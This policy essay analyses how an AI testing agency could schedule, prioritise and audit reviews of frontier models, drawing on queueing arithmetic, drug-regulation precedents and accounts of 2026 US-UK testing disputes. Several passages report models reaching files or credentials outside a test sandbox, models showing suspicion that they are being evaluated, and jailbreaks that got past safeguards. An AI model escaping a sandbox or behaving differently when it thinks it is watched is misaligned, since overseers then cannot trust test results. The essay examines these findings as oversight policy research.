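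### Refusing incomplete applications

Deposits and withdrawal penalties would do little to improve AI reviews, because training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would submit one they didn't intend to release. Requiring models to be ready for testing is more useful, because reviewers can lose days waiting for a version that runs.

Suppose a review takes four weeks, and the team spends one of them waiting for material the developer should have sent at the start. In the standard queueing example, with the team busy 80% of the time, the mean wait is 4 months. If the agency starts each review only after everything has arrived, the review takes three weeks, the team is busy 60% of the time, and the mean wait falls to 1.1 months.

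An AI testing body could count an application as received only once the developer has supplied working versions of the model with and without safeguards, instructions for running them, its own test results, and a description of who will get access. The model should also be close to final, which is the nearest equivalent of owning the land. A developer needn't lose its place for making small corrections. FERC lets an applicant add a generator to an existing request as long as the total capacity stays the same, and a testing body could likewise accept a repaired version that adds no new abilities.

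Officials could use completeness checks to hide their own delays. If the official waiting time begins when the agency accepts an application, a busy agency can improve its figures by returning applications over trivial omissions. It could also keep out a company it disliked this way. A published checklist makes both harder. The agency should also have to list everything that is missing within two working days, and a developer that supplies it within a week should keep its original submission date.

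Small developers will make more mistakes on a first application, so the penalty for an incomplete one should be modest. The FDA keeps a quarter of the fee when it refuses to accept an application, which discourages drug companies from applying too early without shutting them out.

### Grouping similar applications

Grid operators gain a lot from studying plants together because the plants share wires, and the upgrades one plant needs depend on which others get built. AI models don't depend on each other in this way, so grouping them saves time only where reviewers can do some work once for several models, such as building a practice network or examining the base model that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share. Reviewers would still need to examine those two models' safeguards separately.

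Suppose three related models each need four weeks of review, including a week of preparation that the team can do once for all three. If all three are already waiting, reviewing them as a group gives results in weeks 4, 7 and 10, instead of weeks 4, 8 and 12. But if the models arrive in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and the team waits for the last before it starts, the results come in weeks 8, 11 and 14, which is later for every developer than if the team had reviewed the models one by one as they arrived. An agency should therefore group only applications that are already waiting, and release each result as soon as it is ready.

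Grid projects that are studied as a group also tend to withdraw all at once. Interconnection.fyi reports that 126 projects left a single cluster in the Southwest Power Pool after seeing their results. Such withdrawals are a serious problem for operators who have to redo the remaining studies. An AI testing body wouldn't have this problem, since one model's withdrawal doesn't change how dangerous the others are.

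### Brief and full reviews

Most of the possible saving comes from not giving every model a full review. A day of automated tests can help reviewers decide which models to examine first and how thoroughly to examine each one.

The test in the earlier example would flag 17% of all models. Suppose flagged models get a full review that takes a month, and the others get a brief review that takes a week. With 0.8 applications a month, the team would be busy 30% of the time, and the mean wait would fall from four months to about eight days.

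The drawback is that one dangerous model in five gets only a brief review. If a brief review catches 20% of serious flaws and a full review catches 70%, the change adds about 0.6 units of expected harm per model, using the earlier figure of 1,000 units for an exploited flaw. But each model also comes out about 19 weeks sooner, which is worth about 19 units even if its release benefits outsiders by only 1 unit a week. Full reviews for every model would be the better policy only if an exploited flaw were more than about 30 times as harmful as assumed here.

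Those numbers depend on how well a low-budget test can recognise danger, so they may be too favourable. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that policymakers risk underestimating a model's hacking ability if they test it on a small computing budget, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). If a low-budget test finds a dangerous ability, that is good evidence that the model has it, but a negative result may only show that the reviewers stopped early.

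Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A fixed set of short exercises is probably easier to recognise as a test than weeks of varied work by experts.

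It would therefore be unwise to give a model a brief review only because the short test did not flag it. The agency should also have an independent reason to expect little danger, such as the model being smaller and less capable than one that has already passed a full review. The agency could also pick a tenth of the unflagged models at random for a full review. In the example, this would take only 5% of the team's time and would show how often the short test misses something.

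### Reviewing only what changed

Many applications are for new versions of models that reviewers have already examined. Reviewing only the changes saves time, but a series of small changes can produce a very different model even if no single change seems important enough for a full review.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a rule for this in their example safety case, which allows in advance for one year of improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for extra training of up to 10% of the computing originally used. Once the model passes either limit, the developer must prepare a new safety case. They offer these figures as an illustration and haven't tested them, but the method suits reviews well if the agency measures every change from the last full review. Suppose a developer releases four updates, each with 3% more training. No single update comes near 10%, but the fourth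 brings the total since the last full review to 12%, so it needs a full review.

How much a new version was retrained is a poor guide to whether its safeguards still work. In 2023 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. Developers also adjust the separate filters without retraining the model. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which an outside reviewer would want to check. Reviewers should test the safeguards of every new version, however small the change.

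Version numbers aren't a reliable guide to how much a model has changed either. An engineer at Mozilla told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The drop from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 is encouraging, but part of it might be because Mythos 5.2 was more suspicious that it was being tested.

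The agency needs to measure a model's ability directly, as well as its training. It could run the same private tests on each version and start a full review when the score has risen by a set amount since the last full review. It should also start one if the developer plans to publish the weights or give the model powerful new tools, since either can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

### Relying on another country's review

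Two countries that test the same model can share the work, as drug regulators do. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019 with its Australian and Canadian counterparts, a company applies to several countries at about the same time for approval of a cancer drug. The regulators discuss the application, and each then makes its own decision. In the first year, the FDA took a median of 4.2 months to approve a drug and its partners took 4.4. Orbis saves time mainly by removing the gap between a drug's approval in one country and its application in the next. Each regulator still carries out a review, so the programme frees fewer reviewers than its speed suggests.

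Britain's medicines regulator goes further and, since January 2024, has been able to base its approval on a decision by a trusted foreign regulator such as the FDA. In the simplest cases, it aims to finish in 60 days. Relying on another regulator's decision saves much more work, but it can also spread that regulator's mistakes. Aviation authorities around the world, for example, largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, European officials insisted on examining the design themselves before letting the aircraft fly again.

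AI testing bodies have so far agreed to co-operate, but not to accept each other's results. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British and Australian institutes share research findings and information on what models can do under a May 2026 agreement, according to the UK government. To rely on a foreign review, a country would need the full report, including what the reviewers didn't test. That would be difficult with the American centre, which has stopped publishing its evaluations.

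Two countries could divide the tests between them as a sensible middle course. If a review consists of two weeks of cyber tests and two weeks of biological tests, and each country does half, both have complete results in two weeks. Each could repeat a few of the other's tests as a check.

### The American request to hold models back from Britain

The White House moved towards testing in sequence when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers finish before UK AISI got their new models. Politico reported the request on 24 September 2026, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

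The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), published the next day in the London newspaper City AM. The American official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had not given UK AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1, and said access was limited to US organisations at first. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

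A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government said publicly that UK AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and the companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The government did not criticise the request in that response or say what it would change. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

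Suppose each country's team takes a week per review and is busy 80% of the time, so that a result takes five weeks on average, including the wait. If the countries review a model one after another, these average times add up, but if they review it at the same time, the developer waits only for the slowest country.

| Countries reviewing | In sequence | In parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
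| Two | 10 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| Three | 15 weeks | 9.2 weeks |

The parallel figures assume that delays in different countries are independent. If a burst of launches kept every team busy at once, the teams would tend to run late together, and the parallel average would be closer to five weeks.

A developer would face the longer waits only if it delayed its launch until both governments had finished testing, and British law doesn't require that. If it plans to launch 35 days after handing over the model and the American tests take 30, UK AISI has five days left. So testing in sequence is more likely to deprive the public of the British check than to delay the release.

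The American reason deserves some weight, because a model that can find unknown flaws in US government software is a risk in anyone else's hands until those flaws are fixed, and every extra copy without safeguards is another that could be stolen. These risks would justify a short head start while American agencies look for the worst flaws, but they are a weak reason to make British biologists wait for American cyber tests to finish.

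The policy lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, though neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). UK AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

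### Private evaluators

Governments can also accredit private evaluators to do some of the reviews. OpenAI's blueprint would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year, and two of the bills before Congress would leave testing to private bodies.

Khan doubts that this is the best route. She argues that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government reviewers could be faster and more independent than an industry that has to start from nothing. The government already has classified intelligence and secure computing, and could acquire the testing methods and skilled staff it lacks. She also warns that having to pay for audits and evaluations could burden any start-up that reaches the frontier.

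Some arithmetic supports her point about size. If five developers each need six full reviews a year, and each review takes a team one month, the market needs 30 team-months of work a year, which would keep four teams busy about 60% of the time. If each team were a separate firm, most firms would depend on one or two developers for nearly all their review income, and would be reluctant to give them bad news.

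The government's advantages matter little if it can't keep its staff, and the American centre has been losing people. Private firms can usually pay more and hire faster. They can also give evaluators other work in quiet months and call them back when ten models arrive in September. Outside evaluators already have some experience. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Frontier Design, another outside evaluator, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 alongside UK AISI. But private evaluators shorten the queue only if they bring in new experts. If a firm hires three of the government's ten biologists, the total number available for reviews stays the same.

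If governments use private evaluators, developers shouldn't choose or pay them directly. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested this with pollution auditors, whom factories normally hired themselves. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluators paid by developers have the same conflict of interest, but the effect might be smaller because an AI evaluation requires more judgement than a smokestack reading and is harder to recheck.

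Government staff should probably run the classified tests and review the most capable models. Accredited firms could run safeguard tests and review new versions of models that have already passed a full review. This work requires less secret material and makes up much of the volume.

### Fees that pay for more reviewers

A regulator can charge developers for reviews and spend the money on staff, as the FDA has done since 1992. The FDA now charges more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data. If an AI testing body charged $1 million for each of 30 full reviews a year, it would collect $30 million, three times the American centre's present budget. A developer that loses $25 million in profit from a month's delay would recover the fee if paying it shortened the wait by just over a day.

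Extra staff can make a queue much shorter. If 50% more reviewers let a team finish each review in two-thirds of the time, the mean wait in the standard example falls from four months to about three weeks. This estimate is optimistic, because extra staff can't speed up some tests, and new evaluators need training and security clearances before they can help.

Where review is voluntary, fees might also drive some developers away. An agency funded by per-review fees has less money in years with few reviews, and a reason to please the developers that submit the most models. An annual charge on every developer above a certain size would provide steadier income, and wouldn't depend on how many models each one submitted or what the reviewers found. Small companies could have their first review free, as small drug companies usually do at the FDA. Congress would have to let the agency keep the money,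 since American agencies must normally pass what they collect to the Treasury.

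## Who grants priority, and how to keep it from being bought or steered

A fee that every developer pays can shorten the queue for all of them, whereas a fee for going first would speed up one developer's review only by delaying the others. Many developers would pay to go first. In the standard queueing example, with a fifth of applications expedited, an expedited review starts about 3.8 months sooner than an ordinary one. That is worth about $95 million to a developer that loses $25 million in profit with each month of delay.

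With that much at stake, even a small chance of priority is worth pursuing. If a $1 million lobbying campaign raised the developer's chance by two percentage points, it would bring in $1.9 million on average. Exaggerating a claim of urgency costs even less. Officials face temptations too, because granting an early review costs the government nothing. They could offer one as a favour to a company that cooperates on another matter, or make a critic wait.

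### Priority that companies can buy

For more than a decade, American drug companies have bought and sold the right to a faster FDA review. Under a 2007 law, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease can receive a voucher for a priority review of any other drug. Congress added rare childhood diseases in 2012. The company can use the voucher or sell it. Whoever redeems it pays the FDA an extra fee and gets a target review time of six months instead of ten, even if the drug is no better than existing ones.

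The first voucher sold for $67.5 million in 2014, and another sold for $350 million a year later. In the first half of 2025, vouchers sold for $150 million to $160 million each.

Sanofi and Regeneron bought that first voucher for their cholesterol drug Praluent. Amgen had already applied for approval of Repatha, a rival drug that works the same way. The FDA approved Praluent on 24 July 2015 and Repatha on 27 August. Patients got this kind of treatment a month sooner, but the buyers mainly paid to overtake a competitor.

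Congress wanted the vouchers to draw companies into diseases that offer little profit, but there is little evidence that they do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said the vouchers had influenced their decisions, but they had an obvious interest in keeping the programme. A 2019 study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that the childhood-disease vouchers hadn't increased the number of drugs entering trials, though drugs moved from the first phase of trials to the second more quickly. Some vouchers rewarded old work. Knight Therapeutics received one in 2014 for miltefosine, which doctors abroad had used against the parasitic disease leishmaniasis for more than ten years, and sold the voucher for $125 million.

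FDA officials told the GAO in 2016 that the vouchers interfered with their own priorities, since they had to hurry reviews of drugs that didn't otherwise qualify. Buyers also tend to use vouchers on drugs whose applications can be very large, because they treat common conditions. An agency should usually leave a review until later if it is long and delaying it does little harm.

The US patent office sells priority through a programme called Track One, and applicants don't have to show any urgency. In 2025 large companies paid $4,515 on top of the ordinary fees, and small firms paid less. The office aims to reach a final decision within 12 months on average, while ordinary applicants wait more than two years. It limits Track One to 20,000 applications a year, about 4% of the total, so the programme hardly slows the rest of the queue. But the limit was 10,000 when the programme began in 2011,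 and the office has raised it three times as demand grew.

Neither scheme would suit AI reviews. If priority cost $4,515, every developer would buy it. In an auction, the developer in the opening example would bid up to $95 million, while one whose software-repair tool earns $1 million a month would bid less than $4 million, even if hospitals under attack were waiting for the tool. An auction ranks applications by how much the applicants themselves would lose by waiting, and a test based on harm to others excludes those losses.

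A government might still want to reward safety research with a transferable voucher for expedited review, since it would cost taxpayers nothing, but other developers would wait longer for their reviews. If the agency did 30 reviews a year and expedited at most six, five vouchers used in the same year would leave only one expedited review for emergencies.

### Priority at an official's discretion

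In June 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, created the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which companies can't sell. The FDA promised voucher holders a decision one to two months after they submitted a complete application. It chose drugs that served national priorities, including responding to a health crisis, meeting a large unmet need, moving manufacturing to the United States and lowering prices.

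These criteria were public but too broad to limit anyone's choice much. In November 2025 the FDA gave vouchers to weight-loss drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk on the day both companies announced price deals with the White House. This broke no rule, because lower prices were one of the criteria, but it shows how a government can use priority to bargain over something other than a drug's merits. In April 2026 three psychedelic or related treatments received vouchers after an executive order directed the health department to speed up access to drugs for serious mental illness.

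| Route | Who qualifies | Price | Promised time | Yearly limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transferable FDA voucher | Anyone who earns or buys one | $150–160 million in early 2025, plus a fee | 6 months instead of 10 | None |
| Patent office's Track One | Anyone who pays | $4,515 for a large company in 2025 | 12 months on average | 20,000 |
| FDA commissioner's voucher | Companies that officials select | None | 1–2 months | None fixed |

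By November 2026, the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs that got a commissioner's voucher, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. These approvals don't show whether the vouchers went to the right drugs. Experts had consistently questioned how the FDA awarded them, as Barrie (2026) notes in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that drug companies asked for greater openness and a plan for making the pilot permanent.

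Makary left in May 2026. Six unnamed sources told Reuters that the FDA had since shelved the programme, and that companies could still apply but their applications weren't progressing. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, the council of political appointees that had overseen the reviews was dormant. The FDA says the work is "ongoing". Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* counts nine products still in the programme, whose reviews may go back to taking 10 to 12 months. Compass Pathways had completed its application for a psilocybin treatment three days before the news broke, expecting a faster review. When a promise of priority depends on one official, it may lapse once that official leaves, so companies can't plan around it.

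### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government began deciding case by case which AI models could be on the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

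A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had cited national security without giving details, and had so far offered only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards.

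The evidence turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted the order lifted. It also says that researchers at the US testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

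The government had reason to worry. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had itself judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release to the public, so an easy way around Fable 5's safeguards could have been serious. If the Amazon method had exposed Mythos 5's capabilities, a fast shutdown would have been right.

The Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order had disclaimed any requirement for government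 approval. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Its absence had lasted more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top.

Who made the decision, and why, is much less certain. Sexton writes that Amazon alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations with Amazon's chief executive prompted the order. Transformer reports that the testing centre seems to have examined the model only days before it went offline, and that the centre's work had little influence. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. If these accounts are accurate, a company with influential government contacts could get a rival's model withdrawn, and the rival needed similar contacts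 to restore access.

Even critics of Anthropic such as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" orders would lead companies to hold back new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI said it was postponing the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It would first release the model to a small group of vetted partners and share their details with the authorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes OpenAI calling this a "short-term step" while it helped to develop a repeatable process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking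 the customers".

According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, The Information reported on an internal memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be approving access "customer by customer". Altman's public remark makes that report more credible. It is unknown how officials judged the customers, and IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* notes that nobody had published the criteria.

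OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after announcing the delay. Republic World's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 for Everyone After US Delayed Release* relays an Axios report that the White House agreed to the launch only after more meetings and safety evaluations. Neither the concerns nor the evaluation results became public, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

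OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept its first partners, while Anthropic got a legal order after its launch and lost every user of two models. Sexton suspects that the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Department of War, and asks whether a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. He claims that GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 have similar capabilities, but he cites a coding comparison by MindStudio, an AI software company, which is weak evidence of how dangerous either model is. The circumstances also differed, because officials had a report of a specific bypass in Anthropic's case. The record doesn't prove favouritism, but the government can't easily disprove it without written reasons.

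### Who directs the testing centre

The White House had been taking more control of the testing centre since the spring. In April it dismissed the centre's director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic. Unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times report said some officials blamed the dismissal on the administration's feud with that company. The same sources said the White House had the centre take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. They said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who told the centre to stop publishing.

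The three senior officials whom the White House reportedly plans to take from the centre would answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Reuters' October summary of The Information's account, carried by CNA, adds that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. These details came from unnamed officials. The Associated Press relied on two unnamed former officials when it reported the informal arrangement already in place. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) notes that the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

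The administration has a reasonable case for coordination. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders should be closer to where AI decisions are made, citing problems in working with the Commerce Department. A spokeswoman had earlier described AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort". Scheduling reviews well also requires someone who can see every specialist team's workload. Closer links might have helped in June, when the officials who received Amazon's report reportedly didn't know the earlier test results. Some observers also think being near the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

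Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Sexton warns that any administration could use power over model releases for purposes other than safety.

Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders isn't the main problem. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute still publishes findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their summer releases listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The American centre may have reported some in secret, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of its skill. The White House could coordinate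 the review schedule without having any power to change or suppress test results.

Congress could protect the centre by establishing it in law, as a House bill would. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, though officials could still ignore its advice, as they apparently did in June.

### Rules that only some companies have seen

Even impartial officials would treat developers unequally if only some developers knew the rules. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House and asked it to publish its review framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because officials had previewed the framework to a selected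 group and largely left out smaller and open-source companies.

The large companies' head start seems to date from that briefing. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before 4 August. Since then, briefed companies have been able to prepare what officials want, while others have had to guess. If a wrong guess delays a small developer by two weeks, the developer loses more than a quarter of the typical seven-week lead before its review begins.

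Test questions and exact thresholds need to stay secret, but that doesn't justify hiding who may apply, what they must submit, how long officials have and who goes first.

### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

**Published criteria** make it harder for officials to choose a winner first and justify the choice afterwards. The commissioner's vouchers show that publication isn't enough if the criteria are vague. An agency could test its criteria by having two officials separately judge the same ten past claims to priority. If they disagreed on four, the result would depend too much on which official decided.

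Reviewers shouldn't decide whose model goes first, because they might favour a developer whose staff they know or whose model interests them, and an applicant could press them for a good result and an early place at the same time. But if someone else decides, they can miss the reviewers' evidence. In June the officials with the power to act reportedly paid little attention to the people who had tested the model. A career official outside the testing team should therefore decide, after receiving the reviewers' written assessment. A political appointee could overrule that decision, but only by signing a statement of the reasons. Elected leaders would then keep control in a real emergency, and the public would know who had overruled the decision.

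Anthropic could have answered the June order faster if the letter had named the bypass. Written reasons expose mistakes, such as believing that only one model can do something dangerous when others can too. They also discourage favours, since an official who wants to help a friend has to put a false reason on paper.

A cap keeps officials from granting too many expedited reviews when they find it easier to say yes. But if they had used all six of the year's expedited places by June, a hospital under attack in November would have to wait, so the agency should allow exceptions for threats to life. It should also need outside approval to raise the cap, because agencies under pressure from applicants tend to raise it, as the patent office did.

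Penalties for false claims have to be large because lying can save a developer months. If later checks catch half of all false claims, a developer that lies to save 3.8 months still gains time on average unless getting caught delays it by more than 7.6 months. Barring it from the fast lane for a year may not be enough, since a company that rarely has a real emergency would lose little. Officials could also delay its ordinary applications by a total of eight months. They should punish only statements the developer knew were false, or honest companies will be afraid to report an emergency before they are certain of it.

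**A public log** would help outsiders notice favouritism. It should show when each application arrived, when it was complete, when its review began, whether and on what grounds officials expedited it, and which politicians or White House staff had contacted the agency about it. The agency could withhold each entry until the model is released, to protect launch plans. Outsiders could then compare, for example, how officials handled GPT-5.6 and xAI's Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk announced in the same week.

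The numbers in the log would seldom be enough to show whether a developer had been favoured. If one developer submitted 10 of the year's 30 applications, a random draw would give it at least four of the six expedited places about 8% of the time, so getting four would not be strong evidence of favouritism. Someone has to read the cases, and there would be few enough for an auditor to examine every expedited review and every refusal, checking whether the claimed emergency was real and whether anybody used the model to deal with it. The GAO would be a better choice than the Commerce Department's inspector general, because the GAO works for Congress, while the president can dismiss an inspector general. The audit should be annual, because AI models from even two years ago are mostly obsolete, and the GAO took until 2020 to assess the evidence on a drug voucher that Congress had created in 2007.

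### Treating developers alike

After the June order, Anthropic asked for strong regulation, applied by the government "equally across frontier model developers". It wants any use of a power to block models to follow a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, having just lost access to its own product. When Dario Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. But the principle is sound regardless of who proposes it, and equal treatment would also protect Anthropic's rivals.

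To apply it, officials need a way to compare cases. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for safeguard bypasses. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same tasks. Using the scale would at least have required officials to make that comparison before acting. Because the scale would also apply to the companies drafting it, the government should decide what score justifies a shutdown.

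Officials could take the same approach to priority by looking up the most similar earlier case in the log before deciding each request, and explaining any difference in treatment. Hiding the developer's name wouldn't be enough, because there are so few frontier companies that anyone in the field could guess it. Identical rules can also be harder on a small company, which has fewer people to prepare a claim. Officials could help it fill in the form, as long as they held its evidence to the same standard as everyone else's.

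## A worked example with six applications

Suppose one team has just become free and six applications are waiting. All the numbers below are invented, and an agency would need its own, but they are enough to show how the rules for ordering reviews work together and how much depends on each estimate.

| Application, in order of arrival | Review effort (weeks) | Delay cost to others (units a week) | Harm a review would prevent (units) |
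| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship, a large company's best new model | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Minor update to an older model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Small firm's model | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Open-weight model | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Cyber-defence model | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Safety fix for a model already in use | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Delaying the defence model or the safety fix would do a lot of harm for their size, because attackers are already exploiting flaws that the defence model could repair, and the public is using the faulty model that the fix would replace. The last column matters only if a model might be released before its review is finished.

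### How realistic the review lengths are

The review lengths are plausible, though the evidence is thin. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests, which add manual work, took another one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests took several weeks. Reviewers moved to a more intensive level only if they had found something concerning. A minor update might therefore need a week. A flagship model that went through all three levels, taking two, two and four weeks, would need eight weeks.

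Outside evaluators have usually had much less time than that. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists three working days for UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, eight days for Claude Opus 4.5, and three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen only spot-checked it. The figures also don't show how much time the evaluators needed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

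The four weeks for the small firm's model match the 20 working days given as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They would accept more limited access for a minor update.

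Two weeks may be too short for the safety fix. In April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" (a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests) in GPT-5.5. But it couldn't verify that OpenAI's final repair worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). With the next model, UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected to find more. Four private teams also tested the safeguards for more than a month.

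The least realistic assumption is that only one team is available to review the models. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, as Transformer notes, and could probably examine several of these models at once.

### Arrival order and the best order

If no model can be released without a finished review, reviewing the applications in the order they arrive gives a total delay cost of 437.5 units. The best order starts with the highest ratio of delay cost to review effort and ends with the lowest. The ratio is 3 for the defence model, 2.5 for the fix, 1 for the flagship, 0.5 for the update, 0.33 for the open-weight model and 0.25 for the small firm's model.

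| Application | Arrival order: finishes in week | Arrival order: cost | Best order: finishes in week | Best order: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | 8 | 64 | 13 | 104 |
| Minor update | 9 | 4.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Small firm's model | 13 | 13 | 24 | 24 |
| Open-weight model | 19 | 38 | 20 | 40 |
| Cyber-defence model | 22 | 198 | 3 | 27 |
| Safety fix | 24 | 120 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | | 437.5 | | 227 |

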